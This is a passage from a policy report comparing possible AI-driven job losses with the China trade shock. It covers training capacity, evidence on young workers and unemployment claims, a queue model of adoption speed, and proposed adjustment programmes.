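2. Half of them, 1,500, go to the job centre. About half of eligible workers took part in TAA.
3. Half of those, 750, want a course. About half of the participants under the 2009 TAA rules enrolled in one.
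4. A course costs $13,062 and lasts 512 days, the TAA averages for fiscal 2015.
5. Unemployment insurance lasts 26 weeks. For the other 47 weeks of the course, a trainee needs $300 a week to live on.
6. The zone normally has its proportional share of the country's 146,000 WIOA courses a year.
7. The job centre has five advisers, each with 100 clients already. This is a guess, since centres differ widely.
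8. The Labor Department sends a special grant of $520 per lost job, as it did after Tyson closed its plant in Lexington, Nebraska.

| | Needed | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Training places | 750 | About 91 a year, which other people already use |
| Advisers | 15 more, to keep caseloads at 100 | 5, whose caseloads rise to 400 |
| Money for courses | $9.8 million | $1.6 million, enough for about 120 people |
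| Income support during the courses | $10.6 million | Nothing under WIOA |

A caseload of 400 is between El Paso's averages for 1998 and 1999. The zone's ordinary share of the WIOA grants for displaced workers would add only about $0.7 million a year, and the centre would already have committed most of that.

If courses were shortened to five months and cost an assumed $4,000 each, training 750 people would cost $3 million. Nobody would need extra income support, because the courses would finish before unemployment insurance ran out. The special grant would then pay for about half of the trainees, though shorter courses may also achieve less.

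A grant of $10,000 per displaced worker, the same rate as El Paso's, would total $30 million and cover everything in the table. The zone would still have to find 15 advisers and 750 places within months, something El Paso failed to do.

The zone's councils would meanwhile have less to spend. Feler and Senses estimate that each $1,000 of import exposure put about 0.77% of working-age people out of work. If the zone has 150,000 working-age residents and the 3,000 jobs do not come back, 2% of those residents are out of work, equivalent to about $2,600 of exposure. Local spending would then be about $114 a head lower each year, or $26 million in a zone of 230,000 people, about 17 times the special grant. This calculation applies estimates from a gradual shock to a sudden one, and the loss would build up over several years as property values and tax bills adjusted.

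These estimates depend more on the speed of job loss than on any other assumption. If the zone lost the 3,000 jobs over ten years, at 300 a year, about 75 people a year would want a course and advisers' caseloads would rise to about 130. The zone would need to add fewer than one training place for each existing one, instead of eight.

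## What is known about AI job loss and how it compares with the China shock

There is no evidence yet that AI has eliminated 3% of a large area's jobs in a single year. US employment has kept growing since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and economists disagree about whether AI has cut a measurable number of jobs. The clearest sign of possible job losses is among people in their early twenties.

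### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million people a month, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed employment in each group until June 2026.

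Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% in the data to July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Employers seem to have made the change mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. WARN notices miss this kind of job loss. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI does better with written knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate brings to a job, than with what people learn from years of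 practice.

The researchers do not say that AI caused the gap. Some evidence points to AI, since the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and allow for remote work and interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks once they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

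Other researchers have found similar falls. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found a 12.4% relative decline for workers aged 22 to 24 up to mid-2025 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy (reported in Meng and Chen, 2026, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*). Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, notes that studies in the US and the UK have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs since 2022.

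Meng and Chen collect two findings that weaken the case for AI as the main cause. Young workers in exposed jobs also lost ground during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. In Denmark, the decline in young people's employment was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, where one would expect it if AI were responsible. Staff may use AI without encouragement, so the Danish result is not conclusive. AI probably explains part of the 19% gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

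For local adjustment bodies, the age pattern matters as much as the cause. These bodies usually help experienced workers who have lost steady jobs, and that group has hardly been affected so far. Graduates who were never hired have no layoff notice and often cannot claim unemployment insurance.

### National comparisons that find little

Most studies that compare whole occupations find no clear effect. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, tracks occupations more and less exposed to AI in the government's monthly household survey and finds no link between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations has shifted at about the same pace as when computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, though a little faster in the first months, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. Johnston and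 Makridis found that employment grew more in exposed sectors in data up to 2024 (reported in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

A study may find no clear effect because there is none, or because its data are too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen worked out how much job loss the occupation studies could have missed.

1. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers said they spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Over the dates that match the Budget Lab's comparison, each hour spent with AI saved about 0.36 hours.
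2. Suppose employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. An occupation that did 10% of its work with AI would then shrink by about 3.6%. This is the worst case that the time savings could support.
3. Meng and Chen re-ran the Budget Lab's comparison. Employment in the exposed occupations had grown about 1.3% more than in the others, but the margin of error ran from roughly 5% less to 8% more.
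4. Converted to the scale used in step 2, the bottom of that range is a fall of about 3.9%, slightly more than the worst case.

The data are therefore consistent with no job loss, and also with employers having cut one job for every job's worth of time saved. In a workforce of about 160 million, that worst case would mean the loss of 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs, more than the China shock's total of up to 2 million. A loss that large is unlikely, because firms can use saved time to do more work and employees can keep some of it for themselves. But economists could not have detected such a loss with these methods if it had been spread across occupations in proportion to AI use.

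The result is fragile because 3.9 is close to 3.6. Meng and Chen chose some of their settings after seeing the results, and a variant that had ruled out the worst case no longer did when they ran more simulations. They recommend that statistical agencies record how many hours workers in each occupation spend using AI, which would help more than another exposure score.

### California's unemployment claims

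Unemployment insurance claims give California an earlier warning of job loss from AI. Claimants choose their old occupation from a list, and researchers at the University of California match it to an AI exposure score. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) counts claims from the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes customer service representatives and software developers.

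Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations in California up to May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019, a change the researchers judge too small to be statistically significant. In the September data from their *California AI-Unemployment Tracker*, the three-month average of claims from these occupations was about 49,900, down 4.4% from the previous figure. California's unemployment rate was 5.0% in October, down from 5.1% a month earlier (Orozco, 2026, *Unemployment drops in the Tri-Counties*).

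In the San Francisco Bay Area, however, claims from exposed occupations rose by over 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. Among people with bachelor's degrees across California, monthly claims from exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026.

AI is a poor explanation for the peak. The peak came only eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the average exposure of Bay Area claimants had started to rise several months before that. Technology firms were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic at the time. Those cuts are a weaker explanation for the claims that continued into 2026, which the researchers think were partly due to AI.

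They also tested whether the method could detect a real case. They picked six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI, took the layoff dates from WARN notices, and counted claims from those employers' staff. Claims had been running at about 100 a week and rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, especially among workers in exposed occupations. Roughly 58% of the people laid off filed claims within ten weeks.

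The data omit the other 42%, the self-employed, and people who have not worked long enough to qualify. Claims also barely change if employers cut jobs by not hiring. The flat statewide total is therefore compatible with the gap for young workers in the payroll records.

The tracker is still useful to local bodies because it divides California into 14 regions and comes out monthly. California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* lists release dates two to three weeks after each month ends, while the county employment averages in Bartik's proposed aid formula take years to reflect a layoff. But a rise in claims from exposed occupations shows only that people in those occupations are losing jobs, and officials would have to find out why.

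### The case that AI will not repeat the China shock

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organisation, argues that the China shock is a misleading guide to AI because the two affect different people and places. It compares the 5% of workers most exposed to Chinese imports, about 6 million people, with workers in occupations where AI could do much of the work.

Most workers exposed to imports had no more than a high school education, and 6% had an advanced degree. In occupations where AI could do at least half the tasks, most workers have a bachelor's degree, and 18% have an advanced degree. Some of the difference reflects rising education in the whole workforce, but a gap remains when EIG compares each group with other workers of its time. Workers exposed to AI are also better paid, with 43% in the top third of earners, compared with about a third of workers exposed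 to imports.

Imports hurt low-paid workers much more than better-paid ones. Over 16 years, low-paid workers in the most exposed industries lost earnings equal to 1.2 years of their starting pay, compared with similar workers in less exposed industries. The highest-paid third lost almost nothing.

Exposure to AI is also spread more evenly across the country than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had about 5.8 times the average zone's exposure, while the figure for AI is about 1.2. EIG also points out that Americans lose about 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and business closures even in good times, and that most find other work because the losses are spread out. If AI did cause widespread losses, lower interest rates could support spending everywhere, whereas they could not be targeted at a few factory towns.

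These are good reasons to doubt that job loss from AI will look like the China shock, but it may not be milder.

### Exposure and the size of the loss

Chinese import competition eliminated between 1 and 2 million jobs, against 6 million highly exposed workers, so the risk to those workers is known. EIG acknowledges that no comparable rate of job loss exists for AI. Its estimate of the exposed share of the workforce ranges from under 1%, if exposure means AI could do 90% of a worker's tasks, to 27%, if it means AI could do half. Under the broad definition, about 43 million people are exposed, and if one in twenty of them lost their jobs, the total would match the China shock.

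The scores are also uncertain. EIG's scores come from a study in which human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether AI could halve the time a task takes, and current systems can do far more than GPT-4 could. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares its own exposure measure with six others and finds that they differ considerably. A workforce board that bought courses based on one ranking might steer people towards jobs that another rates as exposed.

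Places have the same problem. The 1.2 shows how evenly exposure is spread, and says nothing about how much job loss there will be. Suppose that jobs disappear in proportion to exposure:

| | Average zone loses | Ten most exposed zones lose |
|---|---|---|
| Spread like Chinese imports | 1% of jobs | 5.8% |
| Spread like AI exposure | 1% | 1.2% |
| Spread like AI exposure, five times the total loss | 5% | 6.0% |

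In the last row, the worst-hit zones are hit about as hard as in the first row, and the average zone is hit nearly as hard as they are. A state would then have no spare advisers to send to a hard-hit town, the way Nebraska sent them to Lexington, and workers would have few areas with better job prospects to move to.

An even spread of job losses also depends on employers adopting AI at the same pace everywhere, which they may not. Exposure scores and actual use have a correlation of about 0.67 across occupations, so the scores explain less than half of the variation in use. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites surveys in which 84% to 97% of programmers used AI at work, compared with 22% of people in public service jobs. The Bay Area's unemployment claims may be an early example of losses clustering where adoption is fastest.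 Even with marked clustering, job losses from AI would probably be less concentrated than those from imports, because almost every area has offices and very few made shoes or toys.

### Which exposed workers could adapt

The average exposed worker is well placed to find another job, but 6.1 million are not. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, scored 356 occupations on four traits that affect how people recover from a job loss:

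- savings, because people with money to live on can search for longer;
- age, since in the Great Recession workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44;
- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, especially growing ones;
- how densely populated the places where they work are.

Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median, including lawyers, software developers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million are in occupations that score in the bottom quarter. They are mostly office clerks, secretaries and receptionists, and 86% are women.

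These workers are more geographically concentrated than AI exposure as a whole. They make up 3.9% of employment nationally and up to 6.9% in some metropolitan areas, about 1.8 times the national share. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. Universities and state agencies employ many of the clerks there. These employers may cut jobs more slowly than private firms, and because there are few of them, a local body may find it easier to reach their staff.

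The scores describe occupations, so they hide large differences between people. A 56-year-old network architect with a whole career at one small firm may struggle more than a 30-year-old receptionist in a big city. Manning and colleagues also warn that their evidence comes mostly from local job losses, where related occupations were stable. A factory accountant who lost a job to imports in 2003 could take an accounting job at a hospital. If AI reduces the need for accountants everywhere, the accountant's savings and degree are still useful, but that hospital job may not exist.

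Research on education is less favourable to EIG's argument than the China shock findings suggest. Manning and Aguirre cite a US study in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost about 20% of their wages, while those without a high school diploma lost 3%. A Swedish study instead found smaller losses for the better educated. Graduates usually find work sooner, but they may have more pay to lose.

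Unemployment insurance replaces little of that pay. California pays half of a worker's previous wage, up to $450 a week. A clerk who earned $46,800 a year gets half, while an accountant who earned $90,000 gets about 26%. Savings can cover the difference for a few months, but many families with high incomes also have large mortgages.

### Cities that depend on office work

Autor and colleagues found that well-educated areas recovered from the China shock partly because people left. Moving helps less if the cities people might move to are losing the same kinds of job, so a city with many lawyers and programmers has less reason to expect a recovery from AI job loss than its education levels suggest.

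The city's finances could suffer too, since employers with fewer staff need less office space, and emptier buildings bring in less property tax. Well-paid residents spend more locally and own more expensive homes, so losing one of their jobs could cost a city more revenue than losing a factory job did. Feler and Senses measured how import competition reduced home values and local budgets, but nobody has made similar estimates for AI. Large cities start with a broader tax base than Martinsville had when Tultex closed, and would probably have more time to adjust.

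### How fast it could happen

EIG concedes that its case is weakest if AI arrives much faster than Chinese imports did. Import competition built up over more than a decade, as Chinese firms built factories and American retailers changed suppliers, but an employer can roll out software to thousands of offices in a week.

AI systems are improving quickly. The research organisation METR gives them tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's original tests, this length doubled about every four months, which is roughly an eightfold increase each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated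 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Most of these tasks involve software and have answers a computer can check, which is less true of most office work. METR also asked AI models to design new tests for its researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. When a system finishes a long task only half the time, someone has to notice when it has failed.

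Use of AI has grown far more slowly than its abilities. The share of working hours spent using it rose by at most about half in a year and a half, from 4.1% to 6.3%. Firms are interested in AI. One source that Hyman and colleagues cite puts business adoption at under 10% in 2022 and over 50% by February 2026, but many firms take a long time to reorganise work around the AI tools they buy.

Limited computing power could also slow job loss from AI. Replacing millions of workers would require many more data centres, which take years to build and already face political opposition. EIG notes that prices of information processing equipment have been rising at their fastest pace since 1959.

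These limits can all change. An employer can give a whole piece of work to a model that can work alone for days, so using it takes less reorganisation than using one that answers questions. Hours of use may then become a poor measure too, because an AI agent that processes insurance claims overnight takes up no employee's time.

The speed of job loss would also depend on whether employers lay workers off or leave vacancies unfilled. If 10% of an occupation's workers leave each year, firms can shrink it by 10% a year by not hiring, and would need layoffs only to cut faster. The payroll records suggest that firms have mostly held back on hiring so far, which gives local bodies more time but few layoffs to respond to.

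Anthropic (2026) warns in its policy framework that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. It adds that unemployment insurance systems are not ready for a large shock, since many states still run them on old computers that could not cope with claims during the pandemic. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it has an interest in how governments respond.

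Losing 3% of all US jobs in one year would affect about 4.8 million people, adding 16% to the usual 30 million job losses a year. This increase could be harder to handle than its size suggests. Most people who lose jobs in an ordinary year can look for similar work elsewhere, but people whose occupation is shrinking everywhere have to move into a different kind of work, which takes longer and requires more help.

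### The two shocks side by side

Officials could use customs records and Trade Adjustment Assistance investigations to see which industries and plants competition from China was hurting. Nobody keeps an equivalent record for AI. A firm may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, because investors like that explanation, or it may cut jobs because of AI and not say so.

New jobs are even harder to trace. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compared 72 industries by exposure and found extra jobs at newly opened workplaces in some of them since late 2022. The gain equaled 5.69% of those industries' 2019 employment, but the standard error was 5.72, so it could easily be chance. After the China shock, new jobs took about ten years to outnumber the lost ones. Four years after ChatGPT's release, it is too early to know whether that will happen sooner with AI.

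| | China shock | AI, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 2 million jobs lost; about 6 million workers highly exposed | No clear national loss; up to 27% of workers in jobs where AI could do half the tasks |
| Speed | Built up over more than a decade, then levelled off around 2010 | Length of software tasks AI can do growing about eightfold a year; use at work growing much more slowly |
| Place | Ten most exposed zones had 5.8 times average exposure | Ten most exposed zones have 1.2 times average exposure, but unemployment claims have risen most in the Bay Area |
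| People | Factory workers, mostly without degrees; the low-paid lost most | Young people looking for a first job so far; clerical workers would probably find layoffs hardest |
| Visible cause | Yes, from import records and investigations of individual plants | Rarely; depends mostly on what employers choose to disclose |
| New jobs nearby | Mostly after 2010, and mostly for newcomers and the young | Too early to tell; experienced workers have gained in some occupations |

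## A model of fast job loss and limited capacity to adjust

Past closures and trade shocks can't show what would have happened if the same job losses had come at a different speed. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) studies that question with a formal model. The model holds the total job loss from AI fixed and changes only how quickly the losses occur, so any difference in the results comes from speed.

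### Two speeds of adoption

Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually take over 35% of the work people do now, and that employers have already adopted a tenth of that. Adoption follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, is fastest at the halfway point, and slows again as fewer tasks remain:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-\kappa t}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of eventual adoption that employers have reached after $t$ years, and $\kappa$ (kappa) is the speed of adoption. At the start, $t$ is zero, so $a$ is 1/10. The share of the workforce displaced each year is $0.35 \times \kappa \times a \times (1-a)$, which is largest when $a$ is one half.

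In a zone with 100,000 workers, like the one that lost 3,000 jobs in the earlier example, the two paths would look like this:

| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Speed ($\kappa$) | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Workers displaced in total | 31,500 | 31,500 |
| Rate of displacement at the peak | 2,625 a year | 8,750 a year |

### How a long queue slows everyone in it

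Displaced workers join a queue for training, advice and a new job. The number who get through it each year is

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-rU/Z}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of people in the queue, and $Z$ is the capacity, the most people the system can handle in a year. $r$ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati takes $r$ from records of displaced workers who trained with WIOA money and had a job about six months later. This gives an $r$ of 1.26 a year, so a person would take about nine and a half months without a queue.

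Nobody has measured $Z$. Levy Yeyati's main scenario sets it at 2.625% of the workforce a year, the peak displacement rate on the slow path. In the zone of 100,000 workers, that is 2,625 people a year.

| | Short queue | Medium queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People waiting ($U$) | 500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| $rU/Z$ | 0.24 | 1.20 | 4.80 |
| People who finish in a year ($M$) | 560 | 1,834 | 2,603 |
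| Completion rate per person ($M/U$) | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Average wait if the queue stays this long | 11 months | 16 months | 46 months |

The long queue is four times the length of the medium one, but only 42% more people get through it each year. That annual total is 22 below the ceiling, so anyone else who joins mostly lengthens the wait.

The zone loses 28,000 jobs as adoption goes from 10% to 90%. On the fast path, this takes 4.4 years. Even at full capacity, the system can place only about 11,500 people in that time, which leaves at least 16,500 who are still waiting or have given up. If the same losses were spread over 14.6 years, the system could place 38,500 people, more than the number of jobs lost.

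### Leaving the labour force for good

In the model, some people in the queue leave work for good. Chances to do so, such as early retirement or disability benefits, come up at random about once every three and a half years, and a worker takes one if it is worth more than staying in the queue. Fast job loss makes staying less attractive because it lengthens the wait. It also moves people into their new line of work within a short time, which lowers pay there.

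Levy Yeyati used two pieces of evidence to set how readily people in the model leave the labour force. In a US survey from January 2024, about 8% of displaced workers whose job search had ended had left the labour force, including 4% of those aged 20 to 34 and 18% of those aged 55 to 67. From 2007 to 2011, the monthly chance that a long-term unemployed person would stop looking for work was 9.3%, and ten extra weeks of unemployment benefit lowered it by about half a percentage point.

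The model is set up so that 8% of displaced workers leave for good on the slow path, which matches the survey. It then finds that 26% leave for good on the fast path. In a national workforce of 160 million, that would be about 13 million people on the fast path and 4 million on the slow path, although the same number lose their jobs in both cases.

With half the capacity, 24% leave on the slow path and 45% on the fast one. A place with too few advisers and courses could therefore lose as many workers in a slow transition as a better-prepared place loses in a fast one.

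### How large the gains from AI would have to be

Faster adoption also benefits the country by bringing the higher output from AI sooner. Levy Yeyati asks how large the remaining rise in output per worker would have to be for this benefit to outweigh the extra harm. The harm is the pay that people forgo while they wait, plus the pay that those who leave would have earned. The welfare calculation counts 58% of the second loss as recovered, because time out of work has some value to people. That percentage comes from an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of pay and hours.

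Moving from the slow path to the fast one leaves welfare unchanged if AI raises output per worker by a further 7.2% in total between now and full adoption. If time out of work has no value, the break-even rise is 12.0%, of which 8.1 points come from people leaving and 3.8 from waiting.

Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three estimates of the gain from AI. One is 1.4%, based on the hours that workers say they save. The other two, from the OECD, are 4.1% and 9.4% over ten years. Only the highest estimate exceeds the 7.2% threshold, and none exceeds the 12.0% threshold.

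Those estimates may be much too low for the kind of AI in the model, which does more than a third of all work. The work still to be automated is 31.5% of the total, and pay makes up 60% of output in the model, so by a rough calculation that work costs about 19% of output. To gain 7.2% of output, AI would have to do it for about 62% of what the workers were paid. Software that can do a job often costs far less than that. By the model's accounting, fast adoption could therefore easily produce a net gain for the country even as three times as many displaced workers drop out. That accounting gives their losses no more weight than anyone else's gains.

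The threshold depends most on how much work AI eventually automates. It is 3.8% if AI takes over 25% of work and 9.9% if it takes over 45%. Levy Yeyati also tried different guesses about how crowded the system was at the time of the 2024 survey, and the threshold stayed between 7.1% and 7.9%. With twice the capacity, the threshold falls to 3.4%, and with half, it rises to 9.0%. With a sixth of the capacity, it is 7.6%, lower than with half, but only because so many people leave on the slow path that speed matters less.

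### What one more layoff costs everyone else

Suppose 100 more people join the medium queue in the table, so that 2,600 are waiting instead of 2,500. About 72 of the newcomers get through in a year. But the total number who get through rises by only 37, so 35 fewer of the people who were already waiting get through that year. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

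Levy Yeyati estimates that one more layoff at the peak of the slow path costs a total of 2.51 years of average earnings. The laid-off worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years of that, and the delay to everyone else accounts for 1.29. At the model's average pay of about $1,420 a week, 1.29 years is roughly $95,000.

Five years after the peak, the cost to others is only 0.46 years of earnings. An employer who doesn't pay this cost may therefore cut jobs at the worst moment, even when waiting would prevent more harm than the employer saves by acting early. Doubling capacity lowers the peak cost to others to 0.31 years of earnings, and halving it raises that cost to 1.85 years.

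Beraja and Zorzi (2024) also conclude in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too fast, but their model has no queue for training. Workers lose pay when a machine takes over their occupation and expect to earn more after slowly moving to another. They want to borrow to get through the bad years but can't borrow enough. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate and ignore that workers lose pay just when they are shortest of cash.

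In that model, the best policy is a temporary tax on automation that starts at about 5%, reaches 7% after a decade and falls to almost nothing by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80% in welfare, other workers lose 0.19%, and the overall gain is 0.20%. This gain is small, but Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to changes in pay since 1980, and even on Levy Yeyati's slow path, half of the remaining automation takes only about eight years.

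The two models imply different kinds of help. If workers lack cash, income support would provide much of the benefit. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that wage top-ups worth about $20,000 per affected worker would help as much as the tax does, at a cost far above TAA's budget. If training courses have too few places, cash helps workers get by but doesn't shorten the wait. El Paso's $45 million grant ran into this limit.

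### How realistic is the capacity figure?

A capacity of 2.625% of the US workforce is about 4.2 million people a year. That is 29 times the number of courses that WIOA pays for in a year and over 110 times the 37,119 displaced workers who trained under WIOA in the 2024 programme year. Even the lowest capacity that Levy Yeyati tried, 0.44%, is about 700,000 people.

The figure is less generous than this comparison suggests, because most people who lose a job find another without taking a course, and $Z$ is meant to cover every route back to work. The labour market already absorbs 30 million job losses in a usual year, seven times the assumed capacity. The true figure depends on how many people could move to a similar job elsewhere. People whose occupation is shrinking everywhere may need a year of study, and capacity for that is closer to the number of training places.

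Capacity can also grow. If it grew by 5% a year, the break-even gain would fall only from 7.2% to 6.5%. Capacity would double over the 14.6 years of the slow path but rise by only a quarter over the 4.4 years of the fast path.

The model also assumes that every lost job displaces a worker, which probably makes the slow path look worse than it would be. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of the workforce retires each year, close to the slow path's peak job loss of 2.6%. Employers could then cut many jobs by hiring less, as the payroll records suggest they are doing now. If job loss reached 8.75% a year, firms would have to lay people off.

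### One national queue or many local ones

Levy Yeyati puts every displaced worker in the same queue, as if a college in Ohio with empty seats could teach people in Nebraska. Real queues are mostly local, and an uneven spread wastes capacity. Suppose two zones have a capacity of 2,625 each and there are 5,000 people waiting between them:

| People waiting in each zone | People who finish in a year, both zones together |
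|---|---|
| 2,500 and 2,500 | 3,669 |
| 3,000 and 2,000 | 3,623 |
| 5,000 and none | 2,387 |

When everyone is in one zone, 35% fewer people finish, because the other zone's advisers have nobody to see. The China shock was closer to this case, so a single-queue model would have understated the delays it caused. In the middle row, the busier zone has 1.2 times the average queue, and only about 1% fewer people finish. The ten zones most exposed to AI likewise have 1.2 times the average exposure, so a model that treats the country as one place may be fairly accurate for AI, provided that adoption is as even as exposure.

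Queues could still be longer for some occupations than for others. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) models workers moving between occupations that need related skills, and in some groups of these occupations many people compete for very few vacancies. Childcare workers, for example, face little direct threat from software, but people displaced from other jobs may have the skills to compete with them. Similarly, a college's spare places in welding do little for a town's laid-off secretaries if they all apply for the same course in medical billing.

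### Competing for the same vacancies

In Levy Yeyati's model, everyone who gets through the queue finds a job, though at lower pay if many arrive together. But Janesville had too few jobs for the people who finished their courses. When vacancies are scarce, helping one person get a job can keep someone else from getting it, and two large trials have measured how often that happens.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied intensive job counselling for young French graduates who had spent at least six months without stable work. One lottery set the share of eligible graduates offered counselling in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and a second chose which graduates got the offer. An ordinary trial compares people who get help with neighbours who do not. This design also allowed a comparison with people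 in places where nobody got help.

After eight months, graduates offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than neighbours who weren't offered it. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in places with no counselling, so the net gain was about 0.4 points, which could be chance. By twelve months, the difference between neighbours had also disappeared. In the most competitive job markets, the harm to those not offered counselling was 7.7 points, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

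The 2.1-point estimate is weakly significant, and the researchers could not show that the harm grew with the share of graduates who got counselling. The share counselled may have mattered little because eligible graduates were on average only 19% of young job seekers.

Cheung, Egebark and colleagues ran a similar trial at 72 Swedish job centres (*Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, 2019). Half of the centres gave a randomly chosen group of newly unemployed people more meetings with an adviser. Those people left unemployment 4.6% faster, mostly because advisers pointed them to suitable vacancies. People at the same centres who were not chosen left 3.8% more slowly than people at centres without the scheme.

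The Swedish team found that the others did worse because of competition for jobs, as the harm was much larger where vacancies were scarce. The team found no sign in the records that advisers had less time for them, which would have been the kind of congestion in Levy Yeyati's model, and the scheme had its own funding. Despite this competition, offering the help to everyone lowered unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points in the researchers' simulation, because firms would respond by opening more vacancies.

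These trials make the American results for job centres seem a little less certain. The American lottery took place within each area, so part of the $3,300 gain from seeing an adviser may have been offset by losses among people who could not see one.

They also suggest a check that a workforce board could make before buying more courses. If employers can't fill vacancies while people wait for training places, more places should help. If people with new certificates are still out of work, the town is short of jobs, and more training will mainly change who gets the jobs.

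### Interest rates and a broad shock

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can respond to a national shortage of jobs by cutting interest rates. Cheaper loans lead firms to invest and households to spend, which creates vacancies. EIG therefore expects interest rates to do more about a broad shock than they could for a few factory towns. The group adds that large job losses from AI would come with fast economic growth, which would raise demand for other kinds of worker. In Levy Yeyati's model, by contrast, automation in one part of the economy does not create jobs in the rest.

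Lower rates would do more about scarce vacancies than about scarce training places. When Levy Yeyati made it easier for other sectors to absorb workers without a fall in pay, the break-even gain rose slightly, from 7.2% to as much as 8.0%, probably because anyone who gave up was missing out on better pay.

In November 2026, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh described three possible futures as illustrations rather than forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best one, AI raises output and almost everyone who wants a job has one. In the second, the returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall and unemployment rises. Lower interest rates are well suited to that sort of slump. In the third, growth stays above its long-run average while automation and slow moves between jobs push unemployment up. More spending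 would help less in that case, because the economy would already be growing quickly and the displaced workers would lack the skills for the new jobs.

Inflation could also limit the Federal Reserve's response to job losses. Many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centre construction for faster price rises, and after October's inflation figures many signalled support for higher interest rates, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). If AI job losses came while the building boom was still pushing up prices, the Federal Reserve would have to choose between fighting inflation and supporting employment, and towns waiting for new vacancies could not count on a rate cut.

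## Schemes for AI job loss set against the record

Nobody has yet run a full adjustment programme for people who lose jobs to AI. By December 2026 three American states had passed laws or rules on disclosing AI's part in layoffs, a well-funded nonprofit was setting up pilots, and China had issued national guidance. Researchers had also published many proposals. The two fullest come from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank. Leibenluft's March 2026 paper covers the lessons of TAA, and *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) starts from the view that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for waiting. Most of the schemes face choices that earlier ones faced, beginning with who qualifies.

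### Aid for AI job loss or for any job loss

The obvious template is TAA with AI in place of imports. Before TAA lapsed, Senator Gary Peters proposed extending it to cover automation. Dunn sketched an "AI Adjustment Assistance" with similar benefits, and GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* suggests exploring an automation programme that could grow as job losses rise.

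Someone would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs because of AI. TAA officials had to make the same decision about imports, which led to long waits and, until November 1969, no approvals. Leibenluft thinks officials put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones.

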